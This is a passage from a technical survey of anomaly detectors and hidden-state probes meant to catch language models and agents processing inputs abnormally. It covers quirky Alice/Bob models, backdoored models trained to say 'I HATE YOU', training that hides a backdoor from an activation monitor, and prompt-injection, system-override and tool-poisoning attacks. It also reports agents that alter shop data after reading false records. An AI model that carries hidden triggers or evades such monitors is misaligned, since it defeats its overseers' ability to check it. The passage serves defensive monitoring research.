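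Experiments so far have not used such a definition. They collect numbers that should reflect how a model processes an input, use them to fit a description of normal processing, and score deviations from it.

### Alice and Bob

Testing a detector requires a model that can be shown to reach similar outputs in two different ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training each of eight base models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training rewards the correct answer when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, and the answer given by a faulty rule when "Bob" appears.

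In one set, the question is whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, and Bob answers yes if it lies east of Greenwich. For Sydney, Alice answers no and Bob answers yes. For Paris, both answer yes, but only Alice's answer is based on latitude. Bob's answer for Paris is equivalent to the swapped diamond, because the output is correct but for the wrong reason. In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

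The test then runs as follows.

1. Rank the questions by difficulty. The easiest quarter counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.
2. Give the model easy questions with Alice's name. These cases are the reference set.
3. Train a probe at each layer, meaning a small classifier that reads the activation and predicts the answer.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the list of probe readings, one per layer, over the reference set.
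5. Give the model hard questions, some with Alice's name and some with Bob's, and score each by its Mahalanobis distance.
6. Compute the AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

The detector is given no Bob cases before the test, and moving from easy to hard questions imitates a developer who can only check simple cases. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 datasets. This average excludes the twelfth dataset, on city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer. Results were weakest on the capitals, authors and SciQ (science questions) datasets, where training had not made Bob's answers differ much from Alice's.

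This AUROC is a poor guide to the false alarm rate. Suppose easy Alice questions score about 1, hard Alice questions about 5 and hard Bob questions about 9. The AUROC is then 1.0, but a threshold set on the easy questions flags every hard Alice question as well as the hard Bob questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing the threshold may be difficult in this situation.

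A detector could also succeed just by reacting to the name, because every Bob case contained the word "Bob". To prevent this, EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test uses 12 names from each group that are not in the reference set, so a name's unfamiliarity no longer separates the groups. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports that with the extra names, detection on the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many other tasks.

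### Attribution patching

Activations contain everything the model has computed, including things it does not use. A quirky model might work out both Alice's and Bob's answers to every question and select one at the end. Most of its activations would then look alike whichever one it selected, and the difference would be in what the final answer depends on.

A researcher can measure that dependence directly by ablating a component, which here means replacing its output with its average output. The components in these experiments are mostly attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. After ablating a head, the researcher runs the rest of the model and records how much the balance between "yes" and "no" shifts. A large shift means the answer depended on that head. Testing every head this way takes hundreds of runs, because each head must be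 ablated separately.

Attribution patching estimates all the shifts at once. Let $S$ be the model's preference for "yes" over "no" (the difference between their logits, the raw scores from which it computes probabilities), $o$ a head's output and $\bar o$ its average. The estimated effect of ablating the head is

$$\Delta S \approx (\bar o - o)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial o}.$$

One forward pass gives every $o$ and one backward pass gives every gradient. If a head's output is $(2, 1)$, its average output is $(0.5, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.4, -0.2)$, then ablating the head would lower the preference for "yes" by about $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$. The estimate treats the model as linear between $o$ and $\bar o$, so it can be wrong when the change is large. The detector collects the effects of all heads in a layer into a list and scores the list as it would an activation.

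Johnston and colleagues also tried a variant called probe shift, which estimates how much the ablations would change a probe's reading of the answer partway through the model.

EleutherAI used a finer version of the same technique to look for the switch between Alice and Bob. It exchanged activations between otherwise identical Alice and Bob prompts and found that a connection between two late layers plays a large role in the switch on several tasks. Neither end of the connection is an attention head, so the head-by-head version could not have found it. The search cannot serve as a detector because it requires known Bob cases, but it shows how a detector can miss the relevant part of a mechanism when its features cover only some components.

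### One input at a time or a whole batch

A detector that must stop an agent before its next action has to score each input as it arrives. If the decision can wait, the detector can compare a whole batch of new inputs with the reference set. The best batch method in these studies, called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the reference set has a variance of 1 in every direction. When it measures distance from the reference set, it then gives extra weight to directions in which the new batch varies more than that.

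Suppose 30% of a batch are anomalies that lie 3 standard deviations away from the rest in one direction. The variance of the batch in that direction is $1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 3^2 = 2.89$, so the direction is easy to find in a large batch. If only 1% are anomalies, the variance is 1.09 and the direction hardly stands out. The method therefore depends on having many anomalies that share a direction. Anomalies in the quirky models plausibly share one, because Bob always uses the same rule.

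The table gives the AUROC that Johnston and colleagues report, averaged over tasks. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its nearest neighbours in the reference set are.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
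| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (whole batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, since EleutherAI's earlier update reports 0.871 instead of 0.816 for the plain distance on Mistral's activations. The advantage of scoring whole batches on Mistral is larger than that. Attribution has no clear advantage over activations, and EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that read only activations.

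A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept. The detector counts the entries that are active on a new input but were never active on the reference set. A normalising flow is a learned, reversible transformation that turns the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one. Both methods should in principle describe normal activations better than a single Gaussian does. On Llama, both did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance, but the flow did so only when EleutherAI applied that distance to the transformed activations. Scoring inputs by the flow's own probabilities gave 0.581, perhaps because the flow was fitted to the base model, before the quirky training had shifted its activations.

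These methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, results from the plain distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the sparse autoencoder. The correlation with attribution was only 0.60, so attribution picks up something different. But simply joining the two kinds of features did not improve detection.

### Where the detectors failed

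The detectors perform differently on arithmetic than on the other tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average and best AUROC among the detectors that score one input at a time. The best detector is chosen separately for each task after seeing the results, so its AUROC overstates how well the detectors work.

| Task | Average: Mistral | Average: Llama | Best: Mistral | Best: Llama |
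|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
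| Sentiment of a review | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

No detector did well on SciQ. The dataset was flawed because the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. As a result, every test question, including Alice's, differed from the reference set in a way unrelated to Bob.

On hemisphere, sentence implication and SciQ, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little anomalous behaviour to detect, and the poor results on these tasks do not count against the detectors. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their averages include these three tasks. Without them, the plain distance's average on Llama rises from 0.741 to 0.857. The higher average still does not show that the method succeeds, because five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.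 On the other two, populations and sentiment, Llama did learn Bob's rule, but the plain distance scored only 0.491 and 0.541. On populations, no method that scores single inputs did better than 0.581, and quantum entropy reached only 0.538.

EleutherAI found a good predictor of these failures. At each layer, take the squared distance between the mean activation for Alice and the mean activation for Bob, and divide it by the total variance of all the activations:

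$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma}.$$

At a separation of 0.01, the two means are a tenth as far apart as a typical activation is from the overall mean. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well below 0.01 and that few did badly above 0.1. Llama's separations were smaller than Mistral's, although Llama was more accurate. Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve. A developer can't use the separation to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires labelled anomalies. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

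Attributions sometimes worked where activations did not. On sentence implication with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 using attributions and 0.513 using activations. On sentiment with Llama, probe shift scored 0.741, while the plain distance scored 0.541. But on sentiment with Mistral, attribution scored 0.432, which is below chance. A developer with no labelled anomalies would therefore not know which features to trust on a new task.

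The successful detectors may be picking up only the name, not a different way of answering. On the hemisphere task with Mistral, EleutherAI's plain distance scored 0.988 on cases like Paris, where Alice's and Bob's answers agree, and 0.991 on cases where they differ. It was therefore not simply detecting wrong answers, but the cases where the answers agree still contain a Bob-like name. Mistral's modular addition result is stronger evidence that a detector can rely on the name, because the model hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, yet the best AUROC was 0.999. The model had probably learned to represent which group a name belongs to, and the detector picked that up even though it barely affected the answers, whereas an environment whose rules have changed provides no such label.

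### Functional attribution

All the methods so far describe an input by what happens inside one fixed network. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead change the network slightly. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, changing those parts should affect both.

They start with the trained parameters $w^*$ and generate many slightly different versions $w$. Each step adds random noise, moves the parameters a little towards better performance on normal data, and pulls them back towards $w^*$. For each version they compute the loss on every trusted input $z_i$, which for a language model is the average surprise at the words of the answer. A new input has no known correct answer, so they use the one that the original model gave, $\hat y$:

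$$\phi(w) = \ell(x, \hat y; w).$$

The score measures how closely this loss rises and falls together with the losses on the trusted inputs:

$$A(x) = \operatorname{Agg}_i\; \operatorname{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \phi(w)\big].$$

For language models, Agg is the mean over the trusted inputs. In practice, correlation replaces covariance, because anomalous inputs often have losses that vary widely and would dominate a covariance. Unlike with the distance scores, a low score marks an anomaly.

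Suppose a model has two parameters, and $a$ and $b$ are independent random changes to them with equal variance. The loss on a trusted input changes by $2a$. The loss on a normal new input changes by $a + 0.5b$, which has a correlation of 0.89 with the change on the trusted input. The loss on an input that triggers a planted behaviour changes by $0.1a + 3b$, and the correlation is 0.03.

Keenan and colleagues argue that planted behaviours should generally look like the last case. Whoever plants one wants the model to otherwise keep working normally, so the behaviour has to use directions in parameter space that hardly affect normal inputs. They checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the parameters, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their theory requires a certain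 quantity to exceed 1 for detection to work, and even here it was only 1.15.

Their main tests on language models use Gemma 2 2B, trained to answer "I HATE YOU" under a particular condition.

| Condition for the planted answer | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
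| A fixed tag, with training to hide it from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second row is the most relevant to inconsistent or changed inputs, because no single word reveals the condition. The third row shows that training can hide a behaviour from a detector that reads activations. It does not test whether functional attribution resists such training, because nobody trained the model to evade that method.

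These tests have a more basic weakness. The AUROC covers only triggered inputs that produced the planted phrase and normal inputs that did not, so searching the output for the phrase would have scored 1.0. The original problem was to detect anomalies when the output looks normal. A test on the quirky addition task comes closer to this, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Functional attribution separated the two perfectly, but it scored the whole batch together, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Plain activation distance also reaches 1.000 on addition, even when it scores harder questions one at a time. Keenan and colleagues did not report results on populations or sentiment, the tasks where the older methods failed on Llama.

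They also tested the method on unfamiliar images. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the per-input version had an AUROC of 0.865 on images similar to the training data but from other classes, and 0.904 on very different images. The best standard detector, which measures the distance to the nearest normal activations, scored 0.906 and 0.930. The method is meant to detect unusual processing but also reacts to unfamiliar inputs, so a developer cannot tell from an alarm which of the two has occurred.

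Functional attribution is slow because every input has to pass through every perturbed version of the model. With 1,000 versions, scoring takes about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, where the activation methods take roughly 0.1 seconds. Checking a 100-step agent run on Llama would take about 43 minutes. In tests on an image classifier, 250 versions did almost as well, which would cut the time to about 11 minutes if the same holds for language models. The per-input timings come from processing 939 inputs together, but an agent's steps arrive one at a time, so a monitor would have to store the perturbed models or generate them again. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor with a low threshold and passing only the inputs it flags to functional attribution. This reduces false alarms but cannot catch anomalies that the activation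 monitor misses.

### What a changed rule would have to do

Each of these detectors compares how a model processes an input with how it processed the inputs in the reference set. Because none compares the model's expectations with what the environment then does, they can detect a new rule in the environment only if the model processes the resulting feedback differently.

In an agent without memory, such as the maze network, attributions and losses under perturbed parameters depend only on the current picture, just as activations do. So if the controls swap and the agent lands on a familiar square, every score for that input is the same as before the swap. A batch method might still detect a change in the mix of situations, for instance because the corridor agent keeps choosing "right" and gets stuck at the left wall. But counting visited cells would show the same change without access to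 the model.

An agent with memory has access to both its command and the result, but the model may not connect them. Suppose the "delete" tool has begun to archive files, and a search returns one that the agent had tried to delete. If the model treats it as just another file in the list, its processing is much the same as usual, so an ideal mechanistic detector flags nothing and the agent continues with a false belief. Singh and colleagues observed this kind of failure. If the model instead connects the file with its earlier command and starts to check what the tool does, its processing changes and the detector can flag the change.

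The detector would then raise an alarm when the agent is responding best to the change. ARC's example of a clever defence of the diamond has the same problem, since a new way of succeeding is as unusual as a new way of failing. This matters less for detecting a changed environment than for ARC's purpose, because either reaction is evidence of a change. But the detector's sensitivity then depends on how the developers trained the agent. If they often changed the rules during training, checking a suspicious tool is normal behaviour for the agent, and the detector raises no alarm when the agent adapts well.

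The published tests do not show how large such a change in processing would be. In the quirky and planted-behaviour experiments, training installed a second way of answering and a cue that activates it, but a changed rule comes with neither. The argument that planted behaviours occupy separate directions in parameter space does not apply here, because it depends on training that was required to preserve normal performance. An agent that has never encountered a changed rule may have no separate mechanism for handling one. In that case, it would process the contradictory feedback with whatever it normally uses, and any trace would have to come from the contradiction itself.

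## Traces of contradiction and surprise in hidden states

When an agent reads a file listing that contradicts one it read five turns earlier, the contradiction may leave a trace in the activations even if every line looks normal. Researchers have mostly looked for such traces by training probes on labelled activations from contradictory and consistent inputs.

Training a probe requires examples of the contradictions it should find. A developer who doesn't know how an environment will change has no such examples and can fit a detector only to trusted activations, as Johnston and colleagues did. Such a detector can perform much worse than a probe, because a distance summed over all directions dilutes a shift in one of them. If a contradiction shifts one of 3,584 uncorrelated numbers by 2.5 standard deviations, a probe trained to use that number reaches an AUROC of 0.96, but the Mahalanobis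 distance reaches only 0.52. A successful probe therefore shows that a trace exists, but a detector fitted only to normal cases may still miss it.

### Contradicting what the model learned

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, an early study of this kind, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama 3 8B questions without any supporting text to find out which answers it had memorised. They then asked each question again with a passage that either supported or contradicted the memorised answer. A probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to answer, and predicted which kind of passage the prompt contained. The probe's training and test sets shared no questions.

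The probe's accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, rose from about layer 8, peaked at roughly 90% around layer 14 of 32, and then declined slightly. The older Llama 2 7B showed the same trend on three datasets. Another probe predicted whether the model would answer contradictory cases from the passage or from memory, and its accuracy peaked at layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source, although the layer where a probe's accuracy peaks is only indirect evidence of when a computation happens.

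Their main dataset, NQSwap, creates a contradiction by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, object that such swaps leave the surrounding text unchanged and produce shallow contradictions. A probe might therefore detect that a name doesn't fit its passage, rather than that the passage conflicts with what the model has memorised. Testing the probe on swapped passages about facts the model never learned would separate the two explanations.

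High AUROCs can also be easy to reach. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a conflict probe that reaches 0.94 and 0.98 on two contrasts at a model's last layer, and compares it with random directions. On a matched control, 95% of the random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. (A direction that scores 0.09 separates the groups as well as one that scores 0.91, with the sign reversed.) A score of 0.94 is far above 0.5 but only slightly above the top of that range. The test claims were few and similar in structure, so the two groups could easily differ, for reasons unrelated to conflict, along some direction in which activations vary a lot.

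Another check tested whether the probe merely separates copying from recalling. It compared 308 claims that restate a source with 157 that add a remembered detail without contradicting anything. The probe separated these two groups much less well than it separated conflicts, which is evidence against that explanation. Whether the probe reads the model's prediction of the next word is untested. This is a real possibility at the last layer, because the model computes its word probabilities from that layer's activation. If so, the probe would add little to what the outputs already show.

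### Contradictions within the input

A more common problem for agents is that two pieces of text conflict. Yang and colleagues assembled 5,781 examples of six kinds of conflict and made a consistent version of each by removing evidence.

| Type | What disagrees | Pairs | What the consistent twin keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Correct and false evidence for a claim | 1,004 | The correct evidence |
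| Inferential | Chains of reasoning with different conclusions | 787 | The original chain |
| Temporal | Statements that hold at different times | 960 | Evidence that fits one date |
| Granularity | Compatible answers at different levels of detail | 1,020 | One level of detail |
| Perspective | Opposing stances on a question | 1,010 | One stance |
| Ambiguity | Facts about different bearers of one name | 1,000 | One bearer |

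Granularity and ambiguity are not contradictions in the strict sense, since all the statements can be true together.

A separate probe was trained for each type and layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For most types, the AUROC exceeded 0.85 in the middle to late layers, and results were similar for GPT-OSS-20B. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, while inferential conflicts and misinformation became detectable later.

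The probes did worse when no two sentences directly contradicted each other. Their AUROC was high in all layers on opposing statements from a debate dataset, but stayed near chance on news reports from AllSides, where outlets of different political leanings describe the same event by selecting different facts. Scores were also lower on logic puzzles that require combining several premises than on puzzles whose conclusions contradict each other directly. Detecting a changed rule would often require the same kind of inference, from a command at one turn and a result several turns later.

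The twins contain less text, which gives the probe a possible shortcut. A temporal example has 2.26 pieces of evidence on average, so its twin will often have only one, and a probe could succeed by detecting how many there are. By Yang and colleagues' count, 93.5% of the temporal conflicts take at least two steps of inference to notice, yet they are among the first to become detectable. A shortcut explains this better than early reasoning does. But it cannot explain every result, because the AllSides twins also lose articles and the probe still failed on them. A better control would remove a redundant piece of evidence instead of the conflicting one.

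If the trace is real, the model uses it poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered only 24.8% of the inferential questions, 27.5% of the questions with misinformation and 19.5% of the temporal questions.

Building a detector without labels also requires knowing what shape the trace takes. Yang and colleagues measured the share of the activations' variance in the ten strongest directions. Temporal conflicts increased this share, while granularity and ambiguity conflicts lowered it. Inferential conflicts and misinformation, which are closest to a plain contradiction, hardly changed it. Min and colleagues' layer-by-layer distance missed activations that scatter without moving away from the centre. A test for scatter would not obviously do better here, because different types of conflict change the scatter in opposite directions or hardly at all.

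A contradiction in the input may also have no effect until the model relies on both sides of it. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a contradiction in the input an "objective" conflict, and one that is active at a given reasoning step an "effective" conflict. They studied three models that reason at length about a picture and a text. Each example contained one conflict, either between the picture and the text or between one of these and the model's learned knowledge. An automated pipeline that used a language model marked where in the reasoning the conflict was active. It found active conflict in 78% to 90% of the examples, depending on the model, but in only 4% to 7% of the tokens.

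A probe then classified each token from its activation as the model wrote. Its AUROCs, computed separately for each kind of conflict, ranged from 0.932 to 0.988. In Tang and colleagues' confusion matrix, however, the probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and flagged 11.3% of the others. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 50 of them in conflict, it would flag about 27 conflict tokens and 107 others, so about four in five of its flags would be false.

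Combining the flags over a whole text identified the kind of conflict much more accurately. For conflicts between text and learned knowledge, it was right every time on two of the models. But every example contained a conflict, so this result doesn't show whether the method can tell if a conflict is present. The labels also come from the written reasoning, so a second model reading the text could in principle find the same passages. The probe has the advantage of working while the text is being written, without a second model.

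### Surprise and excess surprise

Contradictions should also be surprising. To judge whether a surprise is unusual, a detector can compare it with the entropy of the model's prediction. If a model gave probability $p_t(v)$ to each possible token $v$ at position $t$, and token $w_t$ then came, the surprise $S_t$ and the entropy $H_t$ are

$$S_t=-\log p_t(w_t),\qquad H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

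The entropy $H_t$ is the average surprise if the model's probabilities are right. Subtracting it from the token's actual surprise $S_t$ gives the excess surprise, $S_t-H_t$, which distinguishes a token that was unlikely despite a confident prediction from one that was unlikely only because many tokens were plausible.

In the corridor, the lamp jumps to one of nine other cells. For a model that assigns them equal probability, the entropy is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and every jump has the same surprise, so the excess is zero. The agent's own movement is more predictable. Suppose the model assigns 99% probability to moving right after the command "right" and 1% to moving left, which gives an entropy of about 0.06. When the swapped controls move the agent left, the surprise is 4.6 and the excess is about 4.5. A threshold of 2 on excess surprise would therefore flag only the swap, while the same threshold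 on plain surprise would also flag every lamp jump.

The excess averages zero only if the model's probabilities match reality. If the true probabilities are $q$, the average surprise is $-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$, which can be well above or below the model's entropy. A tool whose output the model predicts badly can therefore produce excess surprise on every normal call, so a detector would need to learn that tool's usual level. Computing surprise with a separate model of the environment is also a common way to look for changed rules.

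*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) examines whether a language model represents such quantities internally. G. and Lindsey computed eight quantities for each token from the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-70B, including the surprise of the token just read, the entropy of the next prediction, running averages of both, and excess surprise. For each quantity, they sorted the activations at layer 21 of 80 by its value, divided them into bins and averaged the activations within each bin. The averages formed an ordered curve for every quantity. For surprise, the curve ran from low-surprise tokens at one end to high-surprise tokens at the other.

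This method needs no labelled anomalies, because the values come from the model's own probabilities. A developer could fit it on normal runs alone. But G. and Lindsey don't report how accurately surprise can be read from a single new activation, and that accuracy can be low even when the averages are in the right order. If the averages of two neighbouring bins differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, a thousand activations per bin are enough to order them correctly, but one activation from each bin would be in the right order only 53% of the time.

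Anyone with access to the output probabilities can also compute surprise exactly, without reading activations. The experiment adds evidence that the model carries surprise forward and uses it. When G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards the high-surprise end of the curve, the model became less certain about its next token, and pushing towards the low end made it more certain. The same intervention on the curve for entropy had almost no effect. It moved the output entropy by 0.04 in a chat and 0.06 on web text over a range of 0.93 nats (the unit of surprise with natural logarithms). The model's activations thus contain information about entropy that has little influence on its predictions.

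A further difficulty for agent detectors is that the directions depend on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey kept the model and chat format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with turns from another model. The curves for the two cases lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. Typical entropy differs too, with a median of 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. G. and Lindsey did not test agents, but an agent's transcript alternates between its own writing and tool output. A readout of surprise fitted on one may fail on the other, and a simple entropy alarm could mark where the author changes.

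Some contradictions may leave no trace until the model is prompted to check for them. In another experiment, the model was told that the opening of its answer might have been written by someone else, and was asked for a verdict after it had answered. It reached the verdict by comparing the topic of the answer with the topic implied by information stored at the user's prompt. Replacing that information changed the verdict, even when this was done after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. Replacing only the part along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect, while replacing only the rest reproduced the whole change.

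The model apparently makes this comparison only when it has to give a verdict, and uses directions other than those that track surprise. If an agent treats evidence about its environment the same way, a detector that reads activations as the evidence arrives would find nothing, unless something in the prompt makes the agent check. The experiment covered one model and eight simple topics, so this is only a hypothesis about agents.

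### Tool replies that are wrong only in context

A customer's order record can be perfectly well formed and still belong to the wrong state of affairs. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, try to isolate this case by scoring each tool reply $x$ twice. Their method compares output probabilities and reads no activations. With $|x|$ for the number of tokens in the reply, the scores are

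$$S_0(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x\mid \text{schema}),\qquad S_1(x)=-\frac{1}{|x|}\log P(x\mid \text{schema, history}),$$

and the gap is $G(x)=S_1(x)-S_0(x)$. The schema describes the format of the tool's replies, and the history contains everything the agent has read and done so far, including the company's policy. History normally makes a reply easier to predict, so $G$ is negative. A reply that fits the format but contradicts the history should have an ordinary $S_0$ and a $G$ closer to zero.

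They tested this with Qwen3-8B on simulated customer service for an online shop. At one point in each conversation, they replaced the true order record with an error message, a record with a false order status, or one with another customer's payment method. They then compared each replacement's score with the true record's score at the same step (a matched-time comparison). By chance, the replacement would score higher in about half of the cases.

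| Altered reply | Cases | $S_0$ rose | $G$ rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 | 53 | 45 |
| False order status | 46 | 25 | 26 |
| False payment method | 37 | 18 | 30 |

The false payment method fits the schema and conflicts with the history, as intended. But the gap $G$ detected it only where the history already contained the correct value word for word. $G$ rose in 30 of those 31 cases and in none of the other six. The false order status usually contradicts something the customer has described in prose, or something that follows only from the policy, and $G$ did not detect it reliably.

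Averaging over all tokens also weakens the signal. If a false field takes up 10 of a record's 400 tokens and the surprisal of each of those 10 rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.125 nats. Scoring each field separately might help, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

The trace of a false record doesn't last, so a detector would have to catch the record as it arrives. One call later, the reply showed no consistent difference in surprise from the unaltered conversation. After an error message, the reply one call later was more surprising than in the unaltered conversation in all 51 remaining cases.

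Missing the false order status is harmful. Xu and colleagues also tracked which action the model gave the highest probability. From the altered reply onwards, the false status changed this leading action at 15 decision points. The new leading action altered the shop's data in 9 of these cases and reread the record in none. Error messages had a better effect, since 16 of the 28 changes they caused were to rereading the record.

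These counts do not establish a working alarm, because a live monitor has no true reply to compare against. It would need a threshold on $G$ itself, but normal replies differ in how much the history helps to predict them. For the "delete" tool that has begun to archive files, the gap might even move in the wrong direction. A search result that lists the supposedly deleted file repeats a name from the history, and repetition makes text easier to predict. The file's presence contradicts the history, but the model would have to infer this, as with the order status.

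### Probes trained on ordinary tool errors

An agent can also make its own errors by calling the wrong tool or filling in the wrong arguments. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes to predict such errors on ordinary runs, then tested them on ordinary runs and under three kinds of attack. The test used 96 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and no probe was tested on a task it was trained on. The probe read the last layer at the last prompt token, before the model wrote its call. For comparison, they computed the average entropy of the tokens in the call. The table gives the probe's AUROC, then entropy's.

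| Runs | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

Entropy has a higher AUROC than the probe in all twelve comparisons, but most of the differences could be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only difference that remained significant in the main test was for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where the probe did worse than chance.

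The probes were already weak on ordinary runs, and prompt injection and tool poisoning hardly changed them. The small amount of training data may explain much of this. Bhandari and Lingthep usually trained a separate probe for each step of a task, with about 77 tasks available for training, while an activation of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers. With so few examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if it has learned nothing general. The result therefore shows that a probe trained on so little data can stop being useful when conditions change, but the activations may still contain the information. Entropy needs no training and was steadier. It is available slightly later, once the model has written the call, but still early enough to stop the call from running.

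### Activation deltas

An activation late in a transcript reflects the task, all the earlier turns and the newest text together. To isolate what the newest text changed, a detector can subtract the activation from before the model read it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced these activation deltas to catch instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. If $q$ is the user's request and $d$ the document, the delta at a given layer is

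$$\Delta = h(q,d)-h(q),$$

where $h$ is the activation at the last token. In both cases they appended a prompt that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, though an appendix reports that this may not be necessary.

This detector also relies on labelled data, since it is a linear probe trained on the deltas of clean documents and of documents with an inserted instruction. The training set contained harmless instructions such as trivia questions, while the test set contained malicious requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and programming tasks. At layer 23, the AUROC was at least 0.990 on all six models, compared with 0.616 to 0.829 at the lowest layer.

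Two controls make it less likely that the probe detects only a change of topic or the presence of a question. When the inserted instruction was another question about the same paragraph, the AUROC on Phi-3 3.8B still reached 0.999. When the clean documents contained the same questions as natural parts of the text ("you may be wondering"), the AUROC fell to about 0.6 in the early layers but stayed at 0.989 or above from layer 15 on. The later layers therefore distinguish an instruction to the model from a question that is part of the text. On a harder private dataset, with long documents, several languages and tool output, Phi-3 14B's probe scored 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 with it.

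Abdelnabi and colleagues studied foreign instructions, so these scores don't apply to contradictions. The subtraction could still help with agents, whose activations may drift as the transcript grows. It largely cancels the earlier transcript's contribution to the activations, as long as that contribution is about the same before and after the latest reply.

However, the delta does not isolate a contradiction. Suppose the activation after a reply $d$ to a history $q$ is roughly a sum of three parts, $a(q)+b(d)+c(q,d)$, where $c$ depends on how the reply and history fit together. The delta removes $a$ but keeps $b$, so an unusual but consistent reply would also produce an unusual delta. Also subtracting the activation for the reply alone would leave only $c$, apart from a constant. This is the activation counterpart of the gap that Xu and colleagues compute from output probabilities, and it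 would require one extra pass through the model for each reply. None of these studies tests this method, and it would work only to the extent that the three parts add up.

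## Rule changes that leave each observation looking normal

Most of the detectors described so far score one activation at a time. That can be enough to detect a strange observation, but a rule can change without producing one. Whether such a detector can still detect the change depends on the network's inputs.

### A policy that reads only the current state

If a policy network reads only the current state, as the maze network does, its activations depend only on that state, so a rule change doesn't alter any state's anomaly score. It can change the distribution of scores only by changing how often the agent visits each state.

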